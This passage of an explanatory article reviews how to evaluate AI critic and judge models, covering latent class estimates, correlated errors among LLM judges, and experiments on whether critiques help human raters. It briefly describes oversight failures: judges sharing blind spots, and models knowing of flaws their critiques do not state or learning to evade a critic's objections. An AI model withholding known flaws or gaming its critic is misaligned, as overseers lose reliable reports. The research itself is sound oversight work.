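This step uses the independence assumption, because *x* and *y* are products of the critics' separate rates. If Critic A flags an answer and Critic B doesn't, *x* is A's recall times (1 − B's recall).

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) uses data from three radiologists who looked for thickening of the lung lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. At least two of them saw it in 76 men. If those 76 are the true cases, the first radiologist missed 11 of them, or 14.5%. After one round of updating the estimates, a man marked only by the first radiologist has about a 10% chance of being a true case, and that radiologist's estimated miss rate rises to about 17%. With further rounds, it settles at 23.5%. The majority vote overstated the radiologists'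 accuracy because it left out every case that at least two of them missed.

The estimate is very uncertain, though, with a standard error of 11.2 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 45%. The interval is this wide despite a sample of 1,692 men because only about 5% of them had the condition.

The method also needs at least three judges. With two judges there are five unknowns, two rates for each judge plus the prevalence. The judges' verdicts fall into four cells (both, first only, second only, neither), but only three of the counts are free, because the four must add up to the total. With three judges there are seven unknowns and seven free counts, which is just enough.

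With only two judges, many different sets of error rates fit the data equally well, and the result depends on where the algorithm starts. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two language models and used 400 human-labelled items to set the starting values. The human labels therefore provided information about the error rates that the two models' agreement could not.

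### Two critics and two sets of answers

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two judges, in this case diagnostic tests. They apply both tests to two populations with different prevalences and assume that each test has the same error rates in both. Each population supplies three free counts, so there are six in total, matching the six unknowns: a recall and a false-alarm rate for each test, and a prevalence for each population.

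In the invented example, Critic A flags 60% of faulty answers and 22.5% of clean ones, and Critic B flags 50% and 20%. Both read the original 1,000 answers, of which 20% are faulty, and another 2,000 from a weaker model, of which 50% are faulty. The evaluator sees only these counts:

| | Both flag | A only | B only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 96 | 204 | 164 | 536 | 1,000 |
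| Second set | 345 | 480 | 355 | 820 | 2,000 |

Call the two prevalences π₁ and π₂, and let *J*<sub>A</sub> and *J*<sub>B</sub> be each critic's recall minus its false-alarm rate. The evaluator can then solve for all six values:

1. Critic A flags 30% of the first set and 41.25% of the second. The difference, 0.1125, equals (π₂ − π₁) × *J*<sub>A</sub>. Critic B's share rises from 26% to 35%, so 0.09 = (π₂ − π₁) × *J*<sub>B</sub>. Multiplying the two gives 0.010125 = (π₂ − π₁)² × *J*<sub>A</sub> × *J*<sub>B</sub>.
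2. In the first set, both critics flag 9.6% of answers. Unrelated flags would coincide on 0.30 × 0.26 = 7.8%. The excess, 0.018, equals π₁(1 − π₁) × *J*<sub>A</sub> × *J*<sub>B</sub>. In the second set, the excess is 0.028125 = π₂(1 − π₂) × *J*<sub>A</sub> × *J*<sub>B</sub>.
3. Dividing each excess by 0.010125 removes the critics' rates and leaves two equations in the prevalences: π₁(1 − π₁) / (π₂ − π₁)² = 16/9 and π₂(1 − π₂) / (π₂ − π₁)² = 25/9.
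4. Subtracting the first from the second gives (1 − π₁ − π₂) / (π₂ − π₁) = 1, so π₂ = 0.5. The first equation then has two solutions, π₁ = 0.2 and π₁ = 0.8.
5. If π₁ = 0.2, *J*<sub>A</sub> is 0.1125/0.3 = 0.375. Critic A's false-alarm rate is 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.375 = 22.5%, and its recall is 60%. The same steps give 20% and 50% for Critic B.

The other solution, π₁ = 0.8, swaps the faulty and clean labels, and Critic A would flag 22.5% of faulty answers and 60% of clean ones. Both solutions fit the counts perfectly, so the evaluator has to rule this one out by assuming that the critics do better than chance.

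The two sets must also differ in prevalence, because otherwise the second table would show the same proportions as the first and add no information. In this example, even with 3,000 answers and every assumption true, the 95% interval for Critic A's recall runs from about 47% to 73%.

Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. They used one population from a school district, where the estimated prevalence was 2.7%, and one from a sanatorium, where it was 71.7%. They estimated that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates were close to these rates, but the example was easy. With prevalences so far apart, assuming that the Mantoux is perfect gives nearly the same error rates for the Tine.

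### What happens when the assumptions fail

The table below shows the results of the same calculation when one assumption at a time is false. In every case, Critic A's true recall on the first set is 60% and its true false-alarm rate is 22.5%.

| Situation | A's estimated recall | A's estimated false-alarm rate | Estimated prevalence, first set (true: 20%) | Estimated prevalence, second set (true: 50%) |
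|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 60% | 22.5% | 20% | 50% |
| The same errors are easy for both critics | 90% | 22.5% | 11% | 28% |
| The critics share false alarms | 60% | 7.5% | 43% | 64% |
| A catches 70% of errors in the second set | 73% | 22.5% | 15% | 47% |

The second row uses the easy and hard errors from the previous section, with the same mix in both sets. Both critics find the same 78 of the 200 errors in the first set instead of 60, and the model overestimates their accuracy because of the extra agreement. In the third row, both critics flag the same 9% of clean answers instead of the 4.5% that independence would give. The model counts many of these shared false alarms as real errors, so its prevalence estimates are too high.

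In the last row, Critic A's recall rises from 60% on the first set to 70% on the second, perhaps because a weaker model makes more obvious mistakes. The estimate of its recall is higher than both. Medical tests can have the same problem. Walter and Irwig describe a study of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, which assumed that infections are heavier, and so easier to detect, where the disease is more common.

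The evaluator could not detect the problem from the counts because, with six unknowns and six free counts, the estimates in every row reproduce the observed tables exactly.

### What the hidden class means

A latent class model finds two groups of answers that explain the pattern of flags, but it can't establish whether one group contains the faulty answers or, say, the answers that look faulty to language models. Suppose Critic A flags 90% of answers that look faulty to language models and 10% of the rest. If 60% of faulty answers and 15% of clean ones look faulty, Critic A's true recall is 58% and its false-alarm rate is 22%. The latent class model would estimate these at 90% and 10%.

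Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, explains why this error usually makes judges look more accurate than they are. If the judges' verdicts depend on the truth only through the hidden class, and identify that class no worse than chance, the judges' true error rates are at least as high as the model's estimates.

One of Spencer's examples comes from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007). In it, 666 people whose true condition was known had taken three tests for hearing impairment. For the first test, the model estimated a false-alarm rate of 12.9% and a miss rate of 15.9%, but the true rates were 40.1% and 33.6%. The estimates for the other two tests were also much too low.

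Another example resembles giving one critic the same text with three different prompts. Researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade, then compared the answers with university records. The latent class model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of the people who had received a D or an F, but according to the records, it missed 26.2%. Someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or prefers not to mention it, will probably give the same wrong answer to all three questions.

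Spencer also discusses criminal trials, where people may disagree about what the hidden class should be. If a defendant committed the crime but the evidence is weak, "guilty" is factually correct but "not guilty" is legally correct. Similarly, people may disagree about whether an essay is faulty if it makes a bad argument for a true claim. An evaluator who has not defined "faulty" can't expect the model's hidden classes to match the intended meaning.

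### Dependent tests in medicine

Medical researchers have studied dependence between tests for decades. Walter and Irwig report that a 1985 analysis of the Hui-Walter method found that positively dependent errors generally make the estimated error rates too low and can bias the estimated prevalence in either direction. They expect such dependence in practice because clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients.

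Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which were dependent among people with the disease. Across 504 combinations of settings, the model that ignored this dependence overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and sometimes by 40.

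With four tests there are more counts than unknowns, so researchers can check how well the model fits. The usual checks detected a poor fit in 65–74% of the simulated data sets. They identified the dependent pair in only 10–12%, and wrongly suggested that the other two tests were dependent in 50–65%. An evaluator who used these checks to decide which critics to treat as related would often choose the wrong ones.

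Some of the evidence is less discouraging. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports that the bias was generally small when the tests were dependent because another patient characteristic moderately affected both. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) found that wrongly assuming independence is much better than wrongly treating one test as perfect. For critics, a latent class model may therefore measure accuracy poorly but still be better than using one model's verdicts as the answer key.

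Researchers can also model the dependence between tests. In simulations reported in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026), this substantially improved the estimates when the researchers knew which tests were dependent. When they didn't, a model that allowed for dependence between every pair of tests worked reasonably well in simple cases but often failed to reach a stable answer in complex ones.

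The choice of model can change the accuracy estimates. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients. The estimated sensitivity of the laboratory culture ranged from 60% to 74%, depending on which dependencies they assumed.

### Correlated errors between language models

Language models violate the independence assumption, often badly. They share wrong answers, as the previous section noted, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also share more errors, so replacing weak critics with strong ones may make the assumption less realistic.

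*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied panels of language-model judges on tasks with known answers. As the panels grew, their value levelled off at about 2.3 to 3.1 independent judges. Judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing, and panels did little or no better than their best member. Moderate correlations between the judges' errors are enough to cause this. If every pair of *n* judges has errors correlated at *r*, a common formula gives *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) effective votes, so nine judges with a correlation of 0.36 count as 2.3.

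The correlation was even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Critics' errors may be less correlated than this, because some of the correlation in forecasting comes from surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, rather than from shared misconceptions.

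Shared misses are the most dangerous kind for anyone evaluating critics, because critics who miss the same error appear to agree that the answer has no errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this problem in panels of judges that check facts without consulting sources. It tests whether the judges tend to miss the same altered facts, and sends the riskiest "accept" verdicts to a second check against evidence.

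### Evaluating model judges without labels

Agreement between models can still help find errors. Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models to find mislabelled benchmark questions, and compared their method with several others that also need no correct labels. One of these, GLAD, extends Dawid and Skene's idea by estimating each item's difficulty as well as each judge's ability. The table shows how many of each method's 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled.

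| Method | Mislabelled items among the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Land and Bikel's item response method | 95.0% |
| Disagreement with the official answer among the ten best models | 91.5% |
| GLAD | 81.5% |
| Disagreement among all models | 73.5% |

These figures are encouraging, but they depend on GPT-5.4's verdicts. They also show only that agreement can be used to rank items for review, which is easier than estimating each judge's recall.

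Land and Bikel took some precautions against dependence. They chose models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or above. They also left 1,685 items out of the fit because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the official one.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's model to estimate how uncertain a panel's verdict is on each item. The method needs no correct labels and uses majority votes to decide which label each hidden class represents. This rules out the mirror-image solution, in which the labels are swapped, only if the majority is usually right. The paper also points out that a simpler measure, based on how evenly the votes divide, assigns zero uncertainty to any unanimous verdict, right or wrong.

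*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) replaces the independence assumption with a model of how the judges' verdicts depend on one another, still without using labels. However, according to *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on diagnosing schistosomiasis, it is usually very difficult to tell different forms of dependence apart with ten tests or fewer. Evaluators can use more language models than doctors can use tests, but they would still have to check that the hidden class represents what they intend to measure.

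### Adding a small expert-checked sample

A few expert verdicts can reveal a mistake that the counts don't show. In the case where the same errors are easy for both critics, the model estimates that 11% of the first set is faulty, but the true share is 20%. Specialists who read 100 of those answers, chosen at random, would find 20 faulty ones on average. If the model's estimate were right, they would find that many less than 2% of the time.

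The evaluator can then correct the estimate. Critic A flags 30% of the first set, and the model's false-alarm rate of 22.5% happens to be right in this case. With a prevalence of 20%,

0.30 = 0.20 × recall + 0.80 × 0.225,

which gives a recall of 60% instead of 90%. A sample of 100 leaves the prevalence uncertain, so the recall could be anywhere from about 48% to 79%. This is only a little better than the range of 39% to 78% that a sample of the same size gave without the model in the previous section.

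The correction also depends on an accurate false-alarm rate. When the critics share false alarms, the model's estimate of that rate is 7.5%, and the same equation gives an impossible recall of 120%. The evaluator would at least know that something was wrong, and could estimate the false-alarm rate from the clean answers in the sample instead.

A better approach is to fit the model to the expert verdicts and the critics' flags together. According to a National Institutes of Health summary of work by Albert and Dodd, when no cases had a definitive result, the estimated error rates depended on the assumed form of dependence, and the data could rarely show which form was correct. When even a small percentage of cases had a definitive result, the choice of form made little difference.

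Several methods from 2026 use labelled samples in this way for language-model judges. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test of whether a model meets a required standard. The test uses a labelled set to estimate how often the judge is right on good outputs and on bad ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these rates in its estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs, which helps when a critic's recall varies between kinds of answer.

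*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that an evaluator with a panel of judges and a limited number of labels usually does better by keeping the whole panel and using the labels to correct the panel's combined verdict than by using them to find and keep only the best judges. A weak judge can still add information if its mistakes differ from those of the others.

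## Testing whether critiques lead to better decisions

Developers want critics to help people make better decisions about answers. An evaluator can test directly whether they do by having some raters judge answers with critiques and others judge the same answers without them, then comparing how often each group is right. The evaluator needs to know the correct decision for each answer, such as whether to approve it, but doesn't need a full list of its errors.

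Decisions also depend on factors that catch rates and precision don't measure. In the invented example, raters working alone notice 30% of errors, so they mark down 60 of the 200 bad answers. They also approve all 800 clean ones, which means they judge 860 of the 1,000 answers correctly. The table shows what could happen if they also saw Critic A's critiques of the 300 answers it flagged.

| Effect of the critiques | Bad answers marked down | Clean answers marked down | Right decisions |
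|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 60 | 0 | 860 |
| Raters notice 60% of errors in flagged answers | 96 | 0 | 896 |
| Raters notice 40% of errors in flagged answers, but wrongly mark down 24 clean ones | 72 | 24 | 848 |
| Raters notice 60% of errors in flagged answers, but only 10% in unflagged ones | 80 | 0 | 880 |

Critic A's recall and precision are the same in every row where raters see its critiques. In the third row, raters catch 12 more errors than they would alone but still make more mistakes overall. In the last row, raters take the absence of a flag as a sign that an answer is fine and read it less carefully, which would not show up in a test that included only flagged answers.

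### Readers with and without critiques

Saunders and colleagues compared readers with and without critiques on three kinds of summary, giving six conditions. Their best model wrote one summary, and a person wrote the other two, one honest and one meant to mislead, with a hard-to-detect flaw. Six readers who had not seen the source text before each took one condition. They had to write as many different criticisms as they could and rate the summary from 1 to 7, with no time limit.

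For each summary, the model wrote eight critiques with varying amounts of randomness. The researchers removed duplicates and put the critiques that the model scored as most helpful at the top. Readers could see these scores, copy a critique with one click, and edit the copy. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

Readers who saw critiques found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for readers who saw none. Readers with critiques also gave lower ratings on average, 4.9 instead of 5.6. The critiques changed people's judgments, but these figures don't show that the judgments improved, because misleading critiques of good summaries could have had the same effect.

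The better evidence comes from the flaws that writers had hidden in the misleading summaries. As reported earlier, 45% of readers with critiques found these flaws, compared with 27% of readers without them. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 4 to 32 percentage points.

People needed at most about ten minutes per summary, so there was little room for critiques to help. The researchers warn that the benefit might not extend to harder tasks. They had first tried asking people to compare answers, which is closer to the decision RLHF requires, but found that harder to work with. The experiment therefore shows that critiques help people find flaws, but not that they help people choose the better of two answers.

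### Teams of people and CriticGPT

When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts for McAleese and colleagues, the resulting critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own. Raters preferred the edited critiques to those that contractors wrote without the model. The edited critiques were also more comprehensive than the unassisted ones, but no more comprehensive than the model's. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false claims, and someone who wants only to catch as many errors as possible might do as well with the model alone.

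These comparisons measure the quality of the critiques that teams write, not the decisions people make after reading them. The researchers also tested decisions directly, using difficult competitive programming problems:

1. They had ChatGPT write many solutions to each problem, ran the problem's tests, and paired a solution that passed with one that failed.
2. They had a critic write one critique of each solution.
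3. They gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct solution, without letting them run any code.

The critiques didn't significantly help. There was a small improvement, but it could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation for the task. They had to generate many solutions to find pairs that were hard for contractors to tell apart, but the critic got only one attempt at each solution and couldn't spot the remaining bugs. The critic was also an early version the size of GPT-4, without the search procedure that later improved CriticGPT. The result is therefore weak evidence about what current critics can do. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and read the whole repository.

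The experiment shows that a critic can catch many inserted bugs and still not help people make a difficult choice. Evaluators can repeat the experiment with stronger critics. Contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, so a good critic could raise it substantially on the hard ones.

### Experiments with known answers

More recent studies have tested other kinds of AI assistance on questions with known answers. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, raters who saw only the AI's search results and selected evidence were right 73.3% of the time on the sentences where the AI was least confident, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. When the AI's verdict was right, the evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not make them less accurate.

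Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching 84–86%. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong, and they did not do significantly better overall. An evaluator who tested this assistance only on cases where the AI was right would have chosen the wrong design.

The evidence also stopped helping once raters had more experience. In a later round with raters from the same pool, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing these raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An evaluator therefore needs to repeat the test as raters gain experience, even if the critic stays the same.

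Hiding the AI's answer does not guarantee better decisions either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* includes a method in which people answer smaller subquestions without seeing the AI's answer to the main question. On questions the AI had answered correctly, people using this method were right 35.8% of the time, compared with 43.5% for people without help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two further studies of human judges and also concludes that it is hard to help people who see output from an AI they know is usually but not always correct.

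An experiment should also separate the effect of a critique from that of any answer that comes with it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, recruited 32 graduates to answer difficult multiple-choice exam questions. At successive stages, participants worked alone, saw two AI answers, also saw two AI critiques comparing those answers, and finally saw two critiques of those critiques as well. The AI models were two sizes of Qwen2.5. These were the participants' accuracies in three of the tests:

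| Test and AI model | Alone | With AI answers | With answers and critiques | With critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

With the larger model, people's accuracy in mathematics rose by more than 26 percentage points between working alone and seeing the critiques, but 25 of those points came from seeing the AI's answers. The percentages match 64 responses per stage, which would mean that the critiques added one correct response. They added about five in the English test. Critiques of critiques did not help in any of the three tests, but the samples are too small to show whether they are harmful.

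It also helps to compare critiques with other uses of the same effort. In a separate experiment by Wen and colleagues, people wrote all the answers and critiques. People who saw two answers and two critiques were right on 85.9% of civil-service exam questions, compared with 69.7% for individuals answering alone. But a majority vote of five people answering separately, which takes roughly the same effort, was right 83.6% of the time. Critiques had a clearer advantage over the majority vote on school mathematics, with 90.6% correct compared with 81.8%.

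### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Experiments with known answers are useful only if they resemble situations where nobody knows the answer. Raters should not be able to run the tests or look up the solution, and the questions should be hard enough that raters often fail without help. McAleese and colleagues met both conditions in their programming experiment. Even so, objections to a program may be easier to verify than objections to an essay, because people can trace what the code does.

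The critic may also be right less often on open-ended tasks. Suppose critiques raise raters' accuracy by 15 points when the critic is right about an answer and lower it by 20 points when it is wrong. If the critic is right about 80% of answers, the average gain is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 20 = 8 points. If it is right about only half of them, accuracy falls by 2.5 points on average, even though raters respond to good and bad critiques as before.

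An evaluator should therefore report the two effects separately, as Jain and colleagues do. The effects may carry over to a similar open-ended task even if the critic's accuracy does not. To combine them, the evaluator still needs to estimate how often the critic is right on the new task, by judging whether its flags are correct and checking the answers it didn't flag.

### Revising the answer

Another test of a critique is whether following it improves the answer. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised version places the kingdom in Minecraft.

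An improvement after revision doesn't prove that the critique helped, because a second attempt might have been better anyway. Saunders and colleagues therefore had their models revise answers with and without a critique, and people judged whether each revision was better than the original.

Larger models improved their answers both when they revised using a critique and when they revised directly, without one. Critique-based revisions appeared better than direct revisions only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. This takes extra computation, and the model seemed to do at least as well when it used that computation to write several direct revisions and pick the best. Small models hardly improved their answers either way, so a failed revision may mean that the reviser is weak rather than that the critique is bad.

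Revision also shows the damage that false flags can do. Suppose a model revises all 300 answers that Critic A flagged, and fixes the error in each of the 120 that were flagged correctly. If a quarter of the 180 false flags lead it to add an error to a correct answer, it adds 45 errors, and the total falls from 200 to 125. If two thirds of them do, it adds 120 errors, and the total stays at 200.

### Critiques made worse on purpose

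*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which qualities of a critique matter for training. A model drafted a description of a video, and a trained expert wrote a critique explaining what was wrong or missing. The model then revised the description, and the expert adjusted the critique until the revised description was accurate. This produced about 20,000 sets, each containing a draft, a critique and a revised description.

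The researchers used language models to damage the critiques in one way at a time:

- To make a critique inaccurate, they added a false point or replaced a correct detail with a wrong one. For example, "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is wearing blue, not white".
- To make it incomplete, they removed a correction.
- To make it unconstructive, they kept the objection but removed the solution, leaving only "the man is not wearing white".

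They then trained versions of a video model, Qwen3-VL, on the different sets of critiques. They tested how well each version described videos, chose between a draft and its revision, and wrote critiques. They scored the descriptions and critiques with BLEU-4, which measures the overlap in short word sequences with a human-approved text. They scored the choices by the percentage correct, where guessing would give 50%.

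| Critiques used for training | Describing videos (BLEU-4) | Choosing the better description | Writing critiques (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert critiques after a final quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Expert critiques before that check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
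| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

All three kinds of damage made the trained model much worse. A version trained on descriptions, without critiques or preference labels, scored 12.0 for its descriptions and chose correctly 50.9% of the time, so the inaccurate critiques barely helped. The difference between the first two rows is especially relevant to evaluators because it comes from a real quality check rather than artificial damage.

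The results do not show that accuracy generally matters more than completeness, because the inaccurate and incomplete critiques were not damaged by the same amount. For example, if a critique contained only one point, making it incomplete meant replacing it with a false statement that the description was accurate. The BLEU-4 scores may also favour models that have learned to write like the experts. The percentage of correct choices avoids this problem, and it fell sharply too.

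Counting correct flags would not show whether a critique is constructive. Cen and colleagues classify 47% of the summary critiques in the data that Saunders and colleagues released as unconstructive. One critique objected that an answer omitted the African Union's response to remarks by Donald Trump, but did not say what the response was. A reviser could add the response after reading the source article, but not from the answer and critique alone. An evaluator who uses revision as a test should therefore give the reviser the same information the eventual user will have.

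### Sensing a flaw and naming it

A model may be able to detect that an answer is poor without being able to explain what is wrong with it. People relying on its critiques would then make worse decisions than its ability to detect poor answers would allow. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model write two answers to the same question, then choosing between them in two ways. The first method chose the answer that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, a person judged the flaws described in the model's critiques, and the answer with the more serious valid flaw was rejected.

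If choosing answers by the model's estimates works better than choosing by its critiques, the model seems to have information that it doesn't state in its critiques. The researchers found this gap for summaries, and it did not shrink as models got larger. They also found it for a logic puzzle, but not for addition or reading comprehension, where choosing by critiques worked better.

Critiques can work better than a model's own estimate of whether an answer is correct because a person, or a program in the case of the puzzles, checks whether each critique is valid, while nothing checks the estimate. A model that is unsure about an answer can therefore suggest a possible flaw and let the checker decide whether it is real.

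Some of the gap for summaries may come from information that a critique can't usefully express. The researchers suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeler whose summaries are often poor, and lower its estimate without finding any particular flaw.

McAleese and colleagues looked for the same gap in code, using the classifiers they had trained to recognise tampering. Critics often named bugs that the largest classifier had missed, and the classifiers' scores generally didn't predict the critics' performance well. They tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to find out what a model knows, and left the gap to future work.

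An evaluator therefore can't treat a classifier's accuracy as an upper limit on what a critic could catch. But when a model gives an answer a low score and its critic finds nothing wrong, that answer is worth an extra check.

### What users do with critiques

Once a critic is in use, developers can record how people respond to it. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's code reviewer. The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. More than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive.

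These figures show that many programmers find the comments worth acting on, but they don't measure the reviewer's precision. Suppose programmers act on 108 of Critic A's 120 right flags and 45 of its 180 wrong ones. Another critic also writes 300 flags, and 200 of them are right, but it explains them less well, so programmers act on 140 of the right flags and 13 of the wrong ones. Both critics have an acceptance rate of 51%, although Critic A's precision is 40% and the other critic's is 67%.

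People reject correct comments for many reasons, including lack of time and difficulty understanding the problem. In a 2025 talk about the code reviewer, Trębacz said that several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned only after an hour of investigation that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments also found them hard to judge, partly because they hadn't written the code and didn't maintain it.

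Acceptance can also overstate a critique's quality. Programmers often made the changes with help from Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. If that model is wrong about something, it may raise a false objection and then help the programmer act on it.

The lower acceptance rate for code written by Codex is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The reviewer may make more mistakes on this code, or the people responsible for it may know it less well and be less willing to change it. The two groups of changes may also involve different kinds of work. Trębacz and colleagues consider the rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's code, but acknowledge that differences between the groups could bias the comparison.

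Votes are even less informative when few people cast them. Nguyen and colleagues released OpenAIReview as a public website and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, a ratio of 1.44 to 1. But they voted on only 2.5% of the 27,587 comments. The comments they voted on may not be typical, because people might vote mainly when a comment is unusually helpful or annoying.

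Users could also mark a comment as resolved, which was meant to show that they had dealt with the problem. They did so for 24% of the comments they had liked and 41% of those they had disliked. The researchers suspect that people also used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with. If so, counting resolved comments as successes would include some that users had rejected.

None of these responses shows what the critic missed. To find that out, a developer could track problems that appear later. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer accepted code changes have needed follow-up bug fixes, which is closer to the outcome they want. But they don't give figures or compare the changes with similar ones that had no review. A stronger test would hide the reviewer's comments on a random sample of low-risk changes and count later bugs in both groups. It would also show whether programmers become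 less careful when they know a reviewer has approved their code, a risk the researchers take seriously.

### Comparing the trained models

For a critic used in RLHF, the most important outcome is the quality of the model that developers train with its help. McAleese and colleagues would ideally compare the code written by two models, one trained on ratings from people who saw critiques and the other on ratings from people who did not. They considered this too expensive and instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and a better model.

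They say this assumption could fail because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. Even if critiques made ratings more accurate on average, a repeated false objection, like the earlier one about opening files only for reading, could teach the model a bad habit.

The study by Cen and colleagues comes closer to this evaluation than the other experiments described here, because it compares models after training. It shows that worse critiques can lead to a worse final model. But the critiques were themselves part of the training data, whereas in the ideal test they would affect the model only through people's ratings. The study also had no group of raters who worked without critiques.

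A smaller version of the ideal test could use programming tasks with hidden tests. The evaluator would randomly assign raters to work with or without critiques, train a reward model on each group's ratings, and use each reward model to train a copy of the same small model. Both groups should have the same total budget, so if critiques make rating slower, the unassisted group should rate more answers. The hidden tests would show which copy writes better code.

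For essays or advice, there would be no such tests, so people would have to compare the two models' answers, and they might again overlook the errors the critic was meant to help them find. Using the same critic would not solve this, because one of the models was trained on ratings that the critic influenced and may have learned to avoid its objections without avoiding other errors. The evaluator would need experts who had not seen the critic's output and who had enough time to examine each answer closely.
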